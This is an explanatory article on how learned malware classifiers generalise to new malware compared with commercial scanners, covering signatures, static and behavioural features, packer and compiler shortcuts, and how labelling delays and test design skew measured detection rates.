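# Detecting New Malware That Commercial Scanners Miss: How Well Learned Classifiers Generalise as Malware Changes

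## Signatures, classifiers and what counts as new malware

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords, encrypting files for ransom, or giving a stranger control of a computer. Antivirus companies sell scanners that inspect files and block the malicious ones. For a long time scanners worked mainly by recognising malware that an analyst had already examined, so they could miss programs that no analyst had seen. Since the 1990s researchers have tried to detect such programs with classifiers. A classifier is a statistical model that learns from a large collection of malicious and benign files and then scores how malicious any other file looks, including a new one. Researchers have to measure how much new malware a classifier catches that scanners miss, and how long it keeps that ability. The results depend a good deal on what people mean by "new" and "catch".

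### How a signature comes about

A signature is a fixed pattern that identifies malware somebody has already analysed. The simplest kind is a file hash, a short fingerprint computed from every byte of a file. A scanner that relies on a list of hashes can block only exact copies of known malware, because changing one byte changes the hash. A signature can also be a byte sequence, which matches altered copies as long as they still contain it. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method, in which analysts look for a short run of bytes unique to each collected sample of known malware, and the scanner blocks every program that contains it.

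Making a signature takes time. Someone first has to obtain a copy of the malware, often after it has reached a victim or a honeypot, a machine that researchers leave exposed so that malware will infect it. An analyst then has to work out what the program does and choose bytes that benign software does not share. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) cites an estimate of about ten hours of expert work to characterise one malicious program, and a survey in which analysts gave times ranging from hours to weeks. The vendor can send the pattern to customers only after this work is done, so a program's earliest victims get no help from a signature made for it. The delay matters because new malware needs only four hours on average to achieve its goal, according to Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection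 service* (2017).

A signature sometimes catches a file that no analyst has seen, provided the file contains the bytes it matches. Attackers try to prevent such matches, for instance by packing their programs, which means compressing or encrypting the code and attaching a small routine that unpacks it at run time. Packing changes the bytes on disk but not the program's behaviour.

### Scanners learn too

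Commercial scanners now use machine learning alongside older pattern matching. Microsoft's documentation for Defender Antivirus, the scanner built into Windows, lists more than a dozen detection engines. One uses heuristics, which are hand-written rules that flag traits resembling those of known malware. Another is an emulator that unpacks a program and checks how it would behave. Many of the others are machine-learning models, some on the user's computer and some in Microsoft's cloud.

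Microsoft Defender was already using a learned classifier on 3 February 2018, when an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees caught a wave of Emotet, a well-known malware family. This type of model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Microsoft reported in *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) that its engineers had trained the model with LightGBM, a free software library. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) used the same library for the baseline classifiers of its public benchmark of 3.2 million files. A research classifier and one part of a commercial scanner can therefore be the same type of model, though Microsoft's analysed the instructions a program executed under emulation and the benchmark's analyse the file without running it.

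How much of a scanner's performance comes from learning is less clear. Raff and Nicholas described antivirus products in 2020 as predominantly signature-based, and Microsoft's list gives no figure for what each engine contributes. A comparison between a classifier and a scanner is best read as comparing one model, with a threshold that researchers chose, with a finished product that combines several methods and that its vendor keeps updating.

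Most such comparisons use VirusTotal, a service where people and companies submit suspicious files. It passes each file to about 70 scanners. Joyce and colleagues note that these scanners use varying mixtures of signatures, heuristics and machine learning. VirusTotal records every verdict and the date it first received the file. Researchers use this first-seen date as a stand-in for the file's age, though the file may have circulated before anybody submitted it.

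### A new file, a new variant, a new family

The weakest sense of "new" is a new hash, meaning that nobody has recorded this exact file before. New hashes are very common. Microsoft (2026) reported about 4.7 million "net new malware file blocks" a day in its *Digital Defense Report* for July 2025 to June 2026, up from the 4.5 million that Microsoft (2025) gave for the year before. These figures count only what Microsoft blocked, so they leave out malware that its products missed and malware on machines it does not protect. Even so, analysing one day's blocked files at ten hours each would take nearly six million analysts working an eight-hour shift.

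Most new malware files are near-copies of known malware. A lot of malware is polymorphic, meaning it rewrites its own bytes as it spreads, so each copy has a different hash. In 2017 Microsoft found that about 96% of the malware files Defender blocked had appeared only once, on a single computer.

*A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018) shows how far the number of hashes can overstate the amount of novelty. On Wednesday 18 November 2015, a day the researchers chose because it was likely to be busy, a large security company collected 1,261,882 files from its feeds with hashes it had never recorded. Most were not ordinary Windows programs, and many were not malicious; for example, VirusTotal had recently uploaded masses of firmware components. A tool that derives family names from scanners' labels placed 69% of the 172,612 Windows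 programs in 1,057 named families. Two families, both over ten years old, made up about 41% of the Windows programs. Allaple, a polymorphic worm, accounted for 54,097 files. Virut, which infects benign programs and so turns each into a "new" malicious file, accounted for 16,328.

A new variant is new in a stronger sense. Somebody has changed the program itself, perhaps by adding a function or rewriting the part that scanners recognised, but it still belongs to an existing malware family. Microsoft groups malware into families by common characteristics, including attribution to the same authors, and gives each distinct version a letter in sequence, so variant AF follows variant AE. Conficker, a family prevalent in 2008 and 2009, went through five major revisions. A byte signature for one version will match the next only if the author left those bytes unchanged.

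Malware is new in the strongest sense when it belongs to a new family, because there is no earlier version and so no signature left over from one. Joyce and colleagues trained classifiers on a year of files and tested them on the following twelve weeks. Only 2,709 of the 303,000 malicious test files, just under 1%, came from 75 families that were absent from the training year. The true share is probably higher, because their count leaves out families with fewer than ten test files, and about 16% of the malware in the benchmark has no family name.

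The line between a variant and a family is also a matter of judgement. *Taming the mess of AV detection names* (2019), a guide from the antivirus company G DATA, says there is no clear point at which modified source code becomes a new family. Vendors give the same family different names, and malware authors copy code from one another, so a program with a new name may contain old code. Any figure for detection of "new families" therefore depends on the choices of whoever named them.

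New malware differs from a zero-day exploit, although people often confuse the two. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw in legitimate software before its maker has a fix. Malware is the program that runs once the attacker is in, and it may not need a flaw to get there. Microsoft's 2025 report describes the wide adoption of ClickFix, a trick that leads users to run the malicious code themselves. Conversely, an attacker can use a zero-day exploit to deliver a program that every scanner already detects. Of more than 1.6 million malicious files in EMBER2024, only 2,991 are tagged with a vulnerability that they exploit. The tags come from scanner labels, which often omit such details, so this is an undercount, but it suggests that detecting new malicious files is mostly a separate problem from detecting new flaws.

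### Detection rates and false alarms

A classifier gives each file a score and flags the file as malicious if the score is above a chosen threshold. The detection rate, which machine-learning papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of malicious files that score above the threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that do. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A classifier that flags every file has a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate means little without the FPR. The usual practice is to fix the FPR first, for example by setting the threshold at the score that only 1% of benign files exceed, and then measure the detection rate.

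Joyce and colleagues used that method to measure a detection rate of 94.48% at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose the same classifier examines 10,000 files, of which 1% are malware. It catches about 94 of the 100 malicious files but also flags 99 of the 9,900 benign ones, so slightly more than half of its alarms are false.

The share of alarms that are right is the precision. It depends on the base rate, the proportion of malware among the files examined. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f*,

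precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table applies this to 10,000 files, holding the detection rate at 94.48% and the FPR at 1%.

| Share of malware | Malicious files caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,724 | 50 | 99% |
| 1% | 94 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 9% |

The top row matches the EMBER2024 test set, which is half malware by design. The lower rows use assumed proportions of malware, but they are closer to an ordinary computer or company network, where almost everything is benign. This is why Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need an FPR below 0.1%. Reaching that rate means raising the threshold, which lowers the detection rate below 94.48%.

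Saul and colleagues tested a large language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on reports of how 500 malicious and 500 benign programs had behaved in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious files. Gemini recognised 96.2% of the malware, a higher share than the EMBER2024 baseline, though on different files. It also flagged 8.8% of the benign programs. If 1% of incoming files were malware, that would mean about 870 false alarms for every 96 malicious files caught. Saul and colleagues judged the false-alarm rate too high for practical use.

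### Two clocks

Detection rates also change with time, and they do so for scanners and frozen classifiers in opposite directions.

A scanner that misses a new program today may catch it next month, once an analyst has seen it and the vendor has issued a signature. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues looked up their Windows programs on VirusTotal soon after collecting them and had them rescanned a year later. Over that year, 4,684 files went from no detections to at least one. That was roughly a fifth of the files that every scanner had passed at first, but under 3% of all the programs they could look up. At the first lookup, 77% already had five or more detections, as expected in a sample with so many files from old families such as Allaple and Virut. Waiting improves detection mainly for a small group of files, so the overall figures for a sample with many old families will hide the improvement.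 Another 2,281 files lost all their detections over the same year, in many cases because vendors had corrected false alarms.

A frozen classifier, one that nobody retrains, always gives the same file the same score, so scanning the file again later doesn't help. The model's age matters because new files become less like the ones it was trained on, a process known as concept drift. Saul and colleagues trained a classifier on Windows programs from September 2019 and earlier, then tested it month by month. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year.

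A fair comparison has to hold both clocks still. The advantage of a classifier over a scanner is the difference between their detection rates on the same malicious files on the same day:

advantage = classifier's detection rate − scanner's detection rate.

In a hypothetical test, a classifier flags 94 of 100 malicious files on the day they first appear and a scanner flags 80, so the classifier leads by 14 percentage points. A month later, the scanner flags 97 of the same files and the classifier still flags 94, so the classifier trails by 3 points. Both comparisons are correct, but only the first measures detection of new malware. That result also applies only to a model of that age, since the same model might flag far fewer of 100 malicious files that first appear a year later.

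The subtraction does not account for false alarms, so a classifier running at an FPR of 1% can look better than a scanner whose vendor tolerates far fewer. The result also depends on whether "the scanner" means a single product or any of the 70 on VirusTotal, which together are much harder to beat. A classifier with an advantage of zero can still be useful. For example, if two detectors each catch 90 files in 100 but miss a different ten, running both catches all 100.

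Attackers also make the day-one figure harder to interpret. According to research that Saul and colleagues cite, malware developers often submit drafts of their programs to public services such as VirusTotal and keep editing until no scanner flags them. Commercial scanners then face files tuned to evade them, while a laboratory classifier does not. Some of the classifier's advantage may come from being unknown to attackers, and might shrink if they could test against it too.

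## How a classifier recognises a program it has never seen

A classifier can flag a program that no analyst has examined because it scores measurements of the program, and a new program usually shares many measurements with older ones. A new password stealer for Windows, for example, may have a hash that is on no list and match no known signature. A classifier can still measure the structure of the file, read its raw bytes, or use a record of what it does when it runs. Each approach relies on some resemblance to past malware and fails when that resemblance is missing or misleading.

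### From file to score

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with headers that describe how Windows should load the program. The sections that follow hold the code, data and resources such as icons. An import table lists the functions that the program calls from Windows libraries, for instance to open a file or contact a server.

The software that accompanies EMBER2024 first parses the password stealer by finding these parts and reading their fields. It then converts the file into a list of 2,568 numbers, a format that Joyce and colleagues call EMBER feature version 3. Each position in the list has a fixed meaning, so a model can compare any two programs number by number.

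Many of the numbers come from the headers and the import table, such as how many sections the file has, how large they are and which functions it imports. Others don't depend on the file's structure. They include counts of how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, and entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look, which is high for compressed or encrypted data. The software also searches for 76 strings and patterns that may hint at what the program does.

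Version 3 added several clues about how a file was built. One is the Rich header, an undocumented record that Microsoft's build tools leave in a program, which helps identify the compiler. Others come from Authenticode, Microsoft's system for signing programs, and include the number of certificates, whether a certificate is self-signed, and the gap between the newest certificate's date and the compilation date. Another 88 numbers record errors and warnings during parsing, which are useful because malware packed or edited after compilation often does not parse cleanly. Files in other formats, such as Android apps, get only the 696 numbers that do not depend on the PE structure.

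The baseline classifier passes these numbers through 500 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the file's entropy exceeds 7.2. The answers lead to one of at most 64 end points, called leaves, and each leaf holds a positive or negative number. The classifier adds up the numbers from the 500 leaves that the file reaches, *t*₁ to *t*₅₀₀, and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

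score = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*₅₀₀)).

A sum of zero gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 4.1 gives 0.98. The classifier then compares the score with its threshold.

Training builds the trees one at a time. For every training file, the algorithm subtracts the score given by the trees built so far from the correct answer (1 for malicious, 0 for benign). A malicious file with a score of 0.3 has an error of 0.7, so the algorithm tries to build the next tree so that this file lands in a leaf with a positive number. This process is called gradient boosting. Joyce and colleagues also required every leaf to cover at least 100 training files, so each leaf has to describe something that a group of files has in common, unlike a hash, which describes exactly one file.

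### Raw bytes and behaviour

Some models do not use hand-designed features. MalConv, a neural network from 2018, reads a program as a long string of bytes. It turns each byte into a short list of numbers, slides learned filters along the file, and keeps each filter's strongest response, wherever it occurs. A final layer turns these responses into a score. The network can therefore recognise a fragment of code that has moved to a different part of the file. It can also learn any byte pattern that separates malicious programs from harmless ones, even one that has nothing to do with harm.

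Other models classify a program by what it does when it runs. In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (2023), Dambra, Han and colleagues ran each program for up to five minutes on a virtual Windows 10 machine, filled with popular apps and ordinary files to resemble somebody's desktop. Monitoring software recorded the program's calls to Windows functions and countered common tricks that malware uses to detect analysis. From these records they computed about 90,000 features, including the names of files the program touched, the processes it started, the domains it contacted and the keys it wrote in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings.

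Running programs to record their behaviour is slow, and the resulting records are incomplete. A program may do nothing because it detects the sandbox or because the server that should send it instructions has gone offline. In more than half of the malware families that Dambra and colleagues studied, about three-quarters of the files were missing some data for the most useful behavioural features. Static features, by contrast, are almost always available.

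### What new malware shares with old

New malware most obviously shares code with old malware, since authors often reuse it. Dambra and colleagues trained a static model whose features included 13,000 byte sequences, each four to six bytes long. These accounted for about half of the model's total feature importance, a measure of how much each feature helps the model's decision trees separate the classes. Short sequences of processor instructions accounted for another fifth. A static classifier is thus partly a large collection of tiny signatures that the training algorithm chose and weighted, and a malware author who alters one of them leaves thousands of others in place.

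Malware authors also keep using the same build tools and packers. Many don't remove the Rich header, according to research cited in *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti et al., 2020), and most packers leave it intact too.

Markel (2015), in *Machine Learning Based Malware Detection*, trained classifiers on 38 header fields and two measures of entropy. Earlier research had found that these fields often differ between malicious and benign programs. Markel left out fields that a malware author could easily change without affecting how the program runs.

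Some actions are hard for malware to avoid. A password stealer has to read stored passwords and send them somewhere, whichever compiler its author used. Dambra and colleagues trained a model on static and behavioural features together to separate malware from benign programs, and registry activity ranked second among the 15 groups of features. It was almost useless for telling one malware family from another. Their explanation is that many families write to the same registry keys, for example to start automatically with Windows or to switch off security features, and benign programs have little need to. Trident's behavioural rules, from Saul and colleagues, use the same kind of evidence.

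These similarities help the classifier recognise a new variant. Suppose the password stealer is now in the classifier's training set, and an antivirus company has issued a 16-byte signature taken from the routine that decrypts its settings. The malware's author then adds a function, changes the compiler's optimisation setting and recompiles.

| Measurement | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | On the blocklist | Not on the blocklist |
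| 16-byte signature | Present | Absent |
| File size | 412 KB | 418 KB |
| Entropy of the code section | 6.41 | 6.43 |
| Imported functions | 118 | 119 |
| Web addresses in the file | 3 | 3 |
| Compiler in the Rich header | Version A | Version A |
| Code-signing certificates | 0 | 0 |
| Parse warnings | 2 | 2 |

The hash and the signature both fail to match the variant, but the classifier's measurements have barely changed, and a small change affects a decision tree only if it crosses one of the tree's cut-off points. A tree that tests whether the code section's entropy exceeds 7.2 sends both files the same way. Suppose 20 of the 500 trees send the variant to a different leaf, which lowers the sum from 4.1 to 3.5. The score drops from 0.98 to 0.97, still well above a threshold of 0.90. To escape detection, the malware's author would have to push the sum below 2.2, which means changing many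 more measurements.

Joyce and colleagues' results fit this account, since their trees did well on new versions of known families and less well on new families. But files can also resemble each other in ways unrelated to harm. If most of the malware in a training set used one packer, a classifier could score well just by recognising the packer. This is called shortcut learning, and an ordinary test will not reveal it when the test files contain the same shortcut. Researchers look for it by leaving files with a particular packer, compiler or set of families out of training, then testing on such files.

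### Withholding a packer

Packing hides most of a program's code until it runs, so static models should struggle with packed files. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) tested this with UPX, a widely used free packer. After packing, MalConv's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 92.2% on malware and from 90.7% to 68.1% on benign files. The larger drop on benign files was probably because packed files in the training set were more often malicious than benign. Commercial scanners had the opposite problem and did worse on packed malware.

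Aghakhani and colleagues ran the most thorough tests in 2020. They collected 50,724 Windows programs from 2017 and made 341,444 packed copies with nine existing packers and one of their own. They mostly report results for random forests, models in which many separately trained decision trees vote. When the training set contained packed malware but no packed benign programs, the model wrongly flagged 23.4% of packed benign programs, compared with 2.6% of unpacked ones. In a harsher test, they packed the benign training files with some packers and the malicious ones with others, then swapped the packers in the test files. Accuracy never exceeded 12.6%, far worse than guessing, because the model had learned to recognise packers.

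A balanced training set, with benign and malicious files spread evenly over the nine packers, helped a lot. The model missed about 11% of malware and wrongly flagged about 12% of benign files, even when it had trained only on packed programs. This was possible because packers leave parts of the original file intact. Themida, a commercial packer, keeps the Rich header, and that header alone was enough for 89% accuracy on programs packed with Themida. UPX keeps one import from each library the original program used.

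Aghakhani and colleagues then left one packer at a time out of training. For six of the nine packers, the false positive rate on programs packed with the missing packer was between 5% and 17%. For the other three it was 44% (tElock), 47% (PECompact) and 83% (kkrunchy). The model still caught more than 95% of the malware in every case, so an unfamiliar packer mainly caused false alarms. When the researchers instead trained on their own packed copies and tested on packed programs from the wild, the main error was missed malware, at about 42%. This second test is probably the better guide to new malware, because malware authors often write custom packers.

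Encryption can also hide the features a classifier needs, and no training set can remove that limit. The researchers' own packer encrypted the whole program, leaving only its size and entropy as clues. When they removed those two features and selected features again from the rest, accuracy was 50%, no better than chance.

Commercial products had the same bias at the time. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 ordinary Windows 10 programs with Themida, submitted them to VirusTotal, and checked the results from six scanners that relied on machine learning and static features. At least five of the six flagged 553 of these harmless files. Such false alarms annoy users and can corrupt research, because many studies use scanner verdicts to decide which of their training files are malicious.

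Dambra and colleagues' 2023 results were more reassuring. At least 22% of their malware was packed, yet families with more packed files were no harder to detect (the correlation was 0.015). The two studies are compatible because Dambra and colleagues drew training and test files from the same families in this part of their work, so the packers in the test were mostly familiar. Raff and Nicholas wrote in 2020 that static models can classify packed files if the packers are not too novel and the training set represents them properly.

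### Withholding a compiler

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, used the programs collected by Aghakhani and colleagues to examine which features a classifier uses. They trained a neural network called TabNet, then fitted a small, readable decision tree to imitate its verdicts. In their first experiment, all the benign files were unpacked and all the malicious files were packed. The top feature in four of five runs was the text "QQSV", which appeared in 3,018 of 4,396 benign files and fewer than 400 of 4,396 malicious ones.

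QQSV is four consecutive processor instructions read as text. Microsoft's compiler often produces these instructions, and packing scrambles them, so the feature showed that a file was unpacked and which compiler had produced it. When Mohammed and Zhang replaced unpacked benign files with packed ones, the model relied instead on byte patterns from code-signing certificates, which were much more common in benign files. Gradient-boosted trees relied on the same kinds of features. Mohammed and Zhang counted 85–90% of the important features as unrelated to malicious behaviour.

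The classifier is better than it seems from that figure. A certificate doesn't show what a program does, but an attacker has to buy or steal one that Windows will trust, so a missing certificate is evidence of malware. The data also contained no unpacked malware, so traces of an unpacked file were unusually strong evidence that it was harmless. QQSV is a much weaker clue than a certificate, because anyone can use Microsoft's compiler.

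Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested what happens when the compiler changes. The dataset had 184,103 PE files. Canale withheld 3,634 benign files built with Microsoft's compiler, including parts of Python, .NET and PowerShell, and trained the models on malware and on benign programs built with other toolchains (the sets of tools, including the compiler, that turn source code into a program).

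Every method worked well on programs built with familiar toolchains. MalConv caught 99.92% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Even the byte histogram alone reached an AUC of 0.990, where AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one. Because such a crude measurement nearly solves this test, a high score is only weak evidence that a model has learned what makes a program malicious.

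On the withheld toolchain, MalConv's AUC fell to 0.958 and its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell to zero. Detection fell that far because MalConv scored 18% of the withheld benign files above 0.999. Keeping false positives to 1% would require a threshold above nearly all of those files' scores, and no malware scored that high. At a threshold of 0.5, MalConv wrongly flagged 29.9% of the withheld benign files, compared with 0.09% of benign files from familiar toolchains. Gradient-boosted trees on EMBER features kept an AUC of 0.9996 and a detection rate of 99.2%.

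The problem seems to be what MalConv learned from the bytes, not that it read only the first two megabytes of each file. Canale also tested MalConv2, a successor that reads whole files, and its AUC was slightly lower still, at 0.947. Traces of Microsoft's compiler were a sign of a benign program in Mohammed and Zhang's data but apparently a sign of malware in Canale's, because the two collections of benign software came from different places.

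The result favours structural features, but it comes from a single withheld toolchain, and structural models can learn shortcuts too. On macOS, Canale trained a model on header fields from data in which 65% of the malware and none of the benign files were "universal", meaning they contained code for two types of processor. The model's AUC was 0.999 in validation. In the newest two weeks of data, only 17% of the malware was universal, and the AUC fell to 0.54, barely better than chance. A similar shortcut exists on Linux, where 61% of the benign programs used a format that lets them load at any memory address, compared with 0.85% of the malware.

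### Withholding families

Dambra and colleagues trained random forests on 100 files from each of 670 malware families, plus 16,611 benign files from a well-moderated collection of Windows software. The models used static features, behavioural features or both. They then tested the models on 18,000 malicious files from 1,500 families withheld from training.

They also varied how many files each family had in the training set. In the equal version, every family had 24 or 25 files. In the unequal version, which copied the proportions of an existing research dataset, 29% of families had a single file and another 41% had two to five.

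| Features | F1 on known families (equal training) | Unseen families detected (equal training) | Unseen families detected (unequal training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.957 | 81.5% | 65.3% |
| Behavioural | 0.926 | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| Both | 0.948 | 90.8% | 63.7% |

Static features worked better on known families, while behavioural features worked better on unseen ones. This would make sense if static models rely on fragments of familiar code and behavioural models detect actions that many families share. However, the unseen files were all malicious, so the test could not measure a false positive rate on them. The behavioural model may have detected more of them partly because it flags more files of every kind, including benign ones.

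The ranking also reversed on a different set of 16,500 malicious files to which scanners had given only generic names. With equal training, the static model caught 94.3% of these and the behavioural model 80.5%. Many of these files may belong to known families that the scanners failed to name, which would suit a static model. A model using both kinds of feature caught 98.5%.

Training on more families helped both models detect malware from families they had not seen. The static model caught 55.6% of these files when trained on 70 families and 81.5% when trained on 670. Its F1 score on known families stayed between about 0.95 and 0.97 regardless of the number of training families, so tests on known families alone would not have shown that the model trained on 70 families missed almost half of the malware from new ones. The behavioural model caught 83.1% of the files from unseen families when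 trained on 70 families and peaked at 95.8% with 370, before falling to 89.8%.

Training on equal numbers of samples from each family also seemed to help. Dambra and colleagues suggest that a model learns little about a family from one or two examples, so unequal training teaches it to recognise a narrower range of malware. When a few families dominate, the model can do well by learning traits specific to those families, but these don't carry over to new ones.

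This is plausible, but the experiment also changed the number of malicious files and their share of the training data. The equal training set had 16,611 malicious files and 16,611 benign ones, while the unequal set had only 4,821 malicious files. A model trained on fewer malicious files has fewer examples to learn from, and one trained mostly on benign files tends to give every file a lower score. Both effects would reduce detection of unseen families even if every family had supplied the same number of files. A test of family balance alone would need the same number of malicious files in each training set and the same false positive rate for each model.

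## How detection of first-seen malware is measured

The experiments with withheld families relied on malware that scanners had already recognised and named. Testing on new files is harder because nobody knows for certain whether a file is malicious on the day it first appears. If researchers trusted the scanners' verdicts from that day, every malicious file the scanners missed would count as benign. The scanners together would then appear to miss nothing, and any classifier that caught one of those files would appear to have raised a false alarm.

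### Waiting for better labels

Researchers usually record each scanner's verdict on the day a file is first seen, look the file up again weeks or months later, and label it from the later verdicts. They then score both the first-day verdicts and the classifier against those labels.

Waiting before labelling a program helps because scanners add detections over time far more often than they remove them. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, studied 1.1 million programs that reached VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. Of the programs scanned more than once, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25% lost five or more. The researchers labelled a program malicious if at least four of 32 scanners flagged it. In February and March 2015 they had VirusTotal rescan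 every program with fewer than ten detections, which gave vendors at least eight months to add detections.

Joyce and colleagues built EMBER2024 similarly, but with a shorter wait. They selected files on the day VirusTotal first received them and queried the service again at least 90 days later. They used whatever rescans had happened in between, so a file nobody had resubmitted could still have its original verdicts.

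It is uncertain how long researchers should wait before relying on scanner labels. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which scanners detected 66% of malware within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) assumes that labels take about a year to settle. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that most malware studies use a single snapshot of VirusTotal results without considering the wait, which can range from ten days to more than two years. *Don't Pick the Cherry* (2019) reports that one Android detection method's accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 1.0, depending on how fresh the labels were, how the researchers combined scanner verdicts, and which attack scenario they tested.

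Waiting also means the test is always somewhat out of date. *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* (2021) argues that no malware dataset can be both up to date and reliably labelled.

Some malware is still missed by every scanner even after a long wait, so tests label it benign. Suppose a test has 100,000 files labelled benign, and 100 of them are actually malware. A classifier that flags 90 of these 100 files is right, but the test counts 90 false positives. If the classifier's true false positive rate is 0.1%, its measured rate will be about 0.19%. The error would hardly matter at a false positive rate of 5%, but it nearly doubles the rate at the strict settings that real products need.

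The labels can also favour scanners. When a scanner flags a harmless program, its own verdict counts towards the number needed to call the program malicious, so some of its false alarms are counted as correct detections. Miller and colleagues point out this circularity. One remedy would be to leave out a scanner's own verdicts when judging it, but then each scanner would be judged against slightly different labels.

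Files that only a few scanners flag are also hard to label. Zhu, Shi and colleagues observe in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* that scanners often disagree and that researchers combine their verdicts in various ways. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an Android app as malware if at least four scanners flagged it and as goodware if none did. They discarded the rest, about 13% of the apps in their source collection. This makes the labels cleaner but also makes the test easier, because the discarded files are the hardest for scanners to classify.

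### Labels from the future

Late labels cause another problem when researchers use them for training as well as testing. Suppose a password stealer appears on 1 March and no scanner detects it. A variant appears on 20 March, and scanners begin to detect both files in May. A researcher who assembles a dataset the following year labels both files malicious, trains a classifier on the first and tests it on the second. The classifier recognises the variant easily. But a company that trained its classifier on 19 March would have labelled the first file benign. Although the researcher trained on the older file and tested on the newer one, the classifier learned from a label that was not available until May.

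Miller and colleagues retrained a classifier every week and tested it on the following week's files. It caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5% when trained with the labels available at the time, and 91% when the same training files were given later labels. Shuffling the files at random, which let the classifier also train on files from the future, added only about one more percentage point, so almost all of the inflation in the detection rate in this experiment came from the later labels.

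The researchers also measured detection when the correct labels arrived late, at a false positive rate of 1%. Detection was 76% with the original labels, 80% when correct labels arrived after four weeks, 84% when they arrived after one week, and 92% when every file was labelled correctly from the start. A company that labels new files quickly can therefore close part of the gap between 76% and 92%, though malware may go unrecognised for longer than four weeks.

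EMBER2024 probably has a mild form of this problem. Its test weeks directly follow its training year, and each label dates from at least 90 days after the file appeared, so the labels for the last three months of training files did not exist when the test period began. The effect should be smaller than in Miller and colleagues' experiment because it involves only about a quarter of the training year, but the 94.48% detection rate is likely to be a little higher than a company could have achieved at the time.

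### Freezing the product

A vendor may already have a file's hash, or a signature for it, by the time testers get a copy, so the file may not test whether the scanner can detect new malware. *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples* (Berlin and Saxe, 2016) cites research suggesting that large vendors can see malware more than 100 days before it reaches VirusTotal. Disconnecting the scanner from the internet on the day of the test doesn't solve this, because the computer still has the lists of known files that the vendor sent earlier.

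Berlin and Saxe, who worked at the security company Invincea, proposed cutting a product off from all updates for several months, for example 100 days, while testers collect new files. The testers then run the frozen product on those files. By then the rest of the industry has had time to work out which files are malicious, but the product has received no information about them. Because a scanner's signatures and a classifier are frozen at the same time, the test compares how well each generalises.

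Vendors update their products at least daily, but this test deliberately measures a product that is months old. Its result is therefore a better measure of the detection technology than of the protection a customer would get. Files that arrive near the end of the isolation period are also labelled sooner after they appear than files from the beginning, unless testers wait again before scoring them.

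### How many files a test needs

Berlin and Saxe also calculated how many files a test needs for its measured rates to fall within a chosen margin of the true rates with 95% confidence. They treated each file as the toss of a weighted coin, with a small probability that a benign file triggers a false alarm and a much larger probability that a malicious file is detected. They found that a test needs about a million benign files and about ten thousand malicious ones.

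A standard approximation shows where these figures come from. If the measured rate should fall within a fraction *α* of the true rate, then

*N* ≈ 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*α*² × *p*).

Berlin and Saxe allowed an error of half the true false positive rate (*α* = 0.5) and 1% of the true detection rate (*α* = 0.01). The table shows the results of the approximation with those margins.

| True rate | Files needed |
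|---|---|
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 15,000 benign |
| False positive rate of 0.01% | 154,000 benign |
| False positive rate of 0.001% | 1.5 million benign |
| Detection rate of 95% | 2,000 malicious |
| Detection rate of 80% | 9,600 malicious |
| Detection rate of 50% | 38,400 malicious |

The million benign files are therefore needed only to measure very low false positive rates. In each of the first three rows, the test is just large enough to produce about 15 false alarms. With fewer, the measured rate is mostly guesswork. EMBER2024's test set has roughly 300,000 benign files, which is enough to measure a rate of 0.01% but not 0.001%.

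Small tests also tend to make a product look better than it is. If the true false positive rate is 0.01% and each test uses 1,000 benign files, nine tests in ten will produce no false alarms and report a rate of zero. Occasionally a test will produce one false alarm, and the measured rate will be ten times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but a single test usually gives too low a figure. High detection rates tend to err in the other direction, so tests with under 1,000 malicious files overstate detection more often than they understate it.

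These calculations assume that every file is independent, but the files in malware collections are far from independent. The 54,097 copies of Allaple that one company received in a single day are closer to one observation than to 54,097, so a test full of polymorphic malware needs many more files than the table suggests.

The results also depend on which benign files are in the test. An office network mostly runs common business software, while a home computer may have obscure programs from download sites. Berlin and Saxe suggested measuring the rates separately for each category of file, then weighting the categories to match the mix of files on a particular customer's computers.

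### Why random splits inflate results

Miller and colleagues describe cross-validation as the most common way to measure malware detection. In the ten-fold version, researchers shuffle all their files and divide them into ten parts. They train a classifier on nine parts, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been tested on. The method works well when future files resemble past ones, but malware authors keep changing their programs.

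Shuffling puts variants of the same program on both sides of the split. If a family has 50 files, about 45 land in training and five in the test, so the classifier has nearly always trained on close relatives of the test files. In real use, the first member of a new family arrives with no relatives in the training set. Shuffling also lets the classifier learn from future software. It might pick up a Windows function that programs began to import only in the final month, and use it to classify a test file from the same month.

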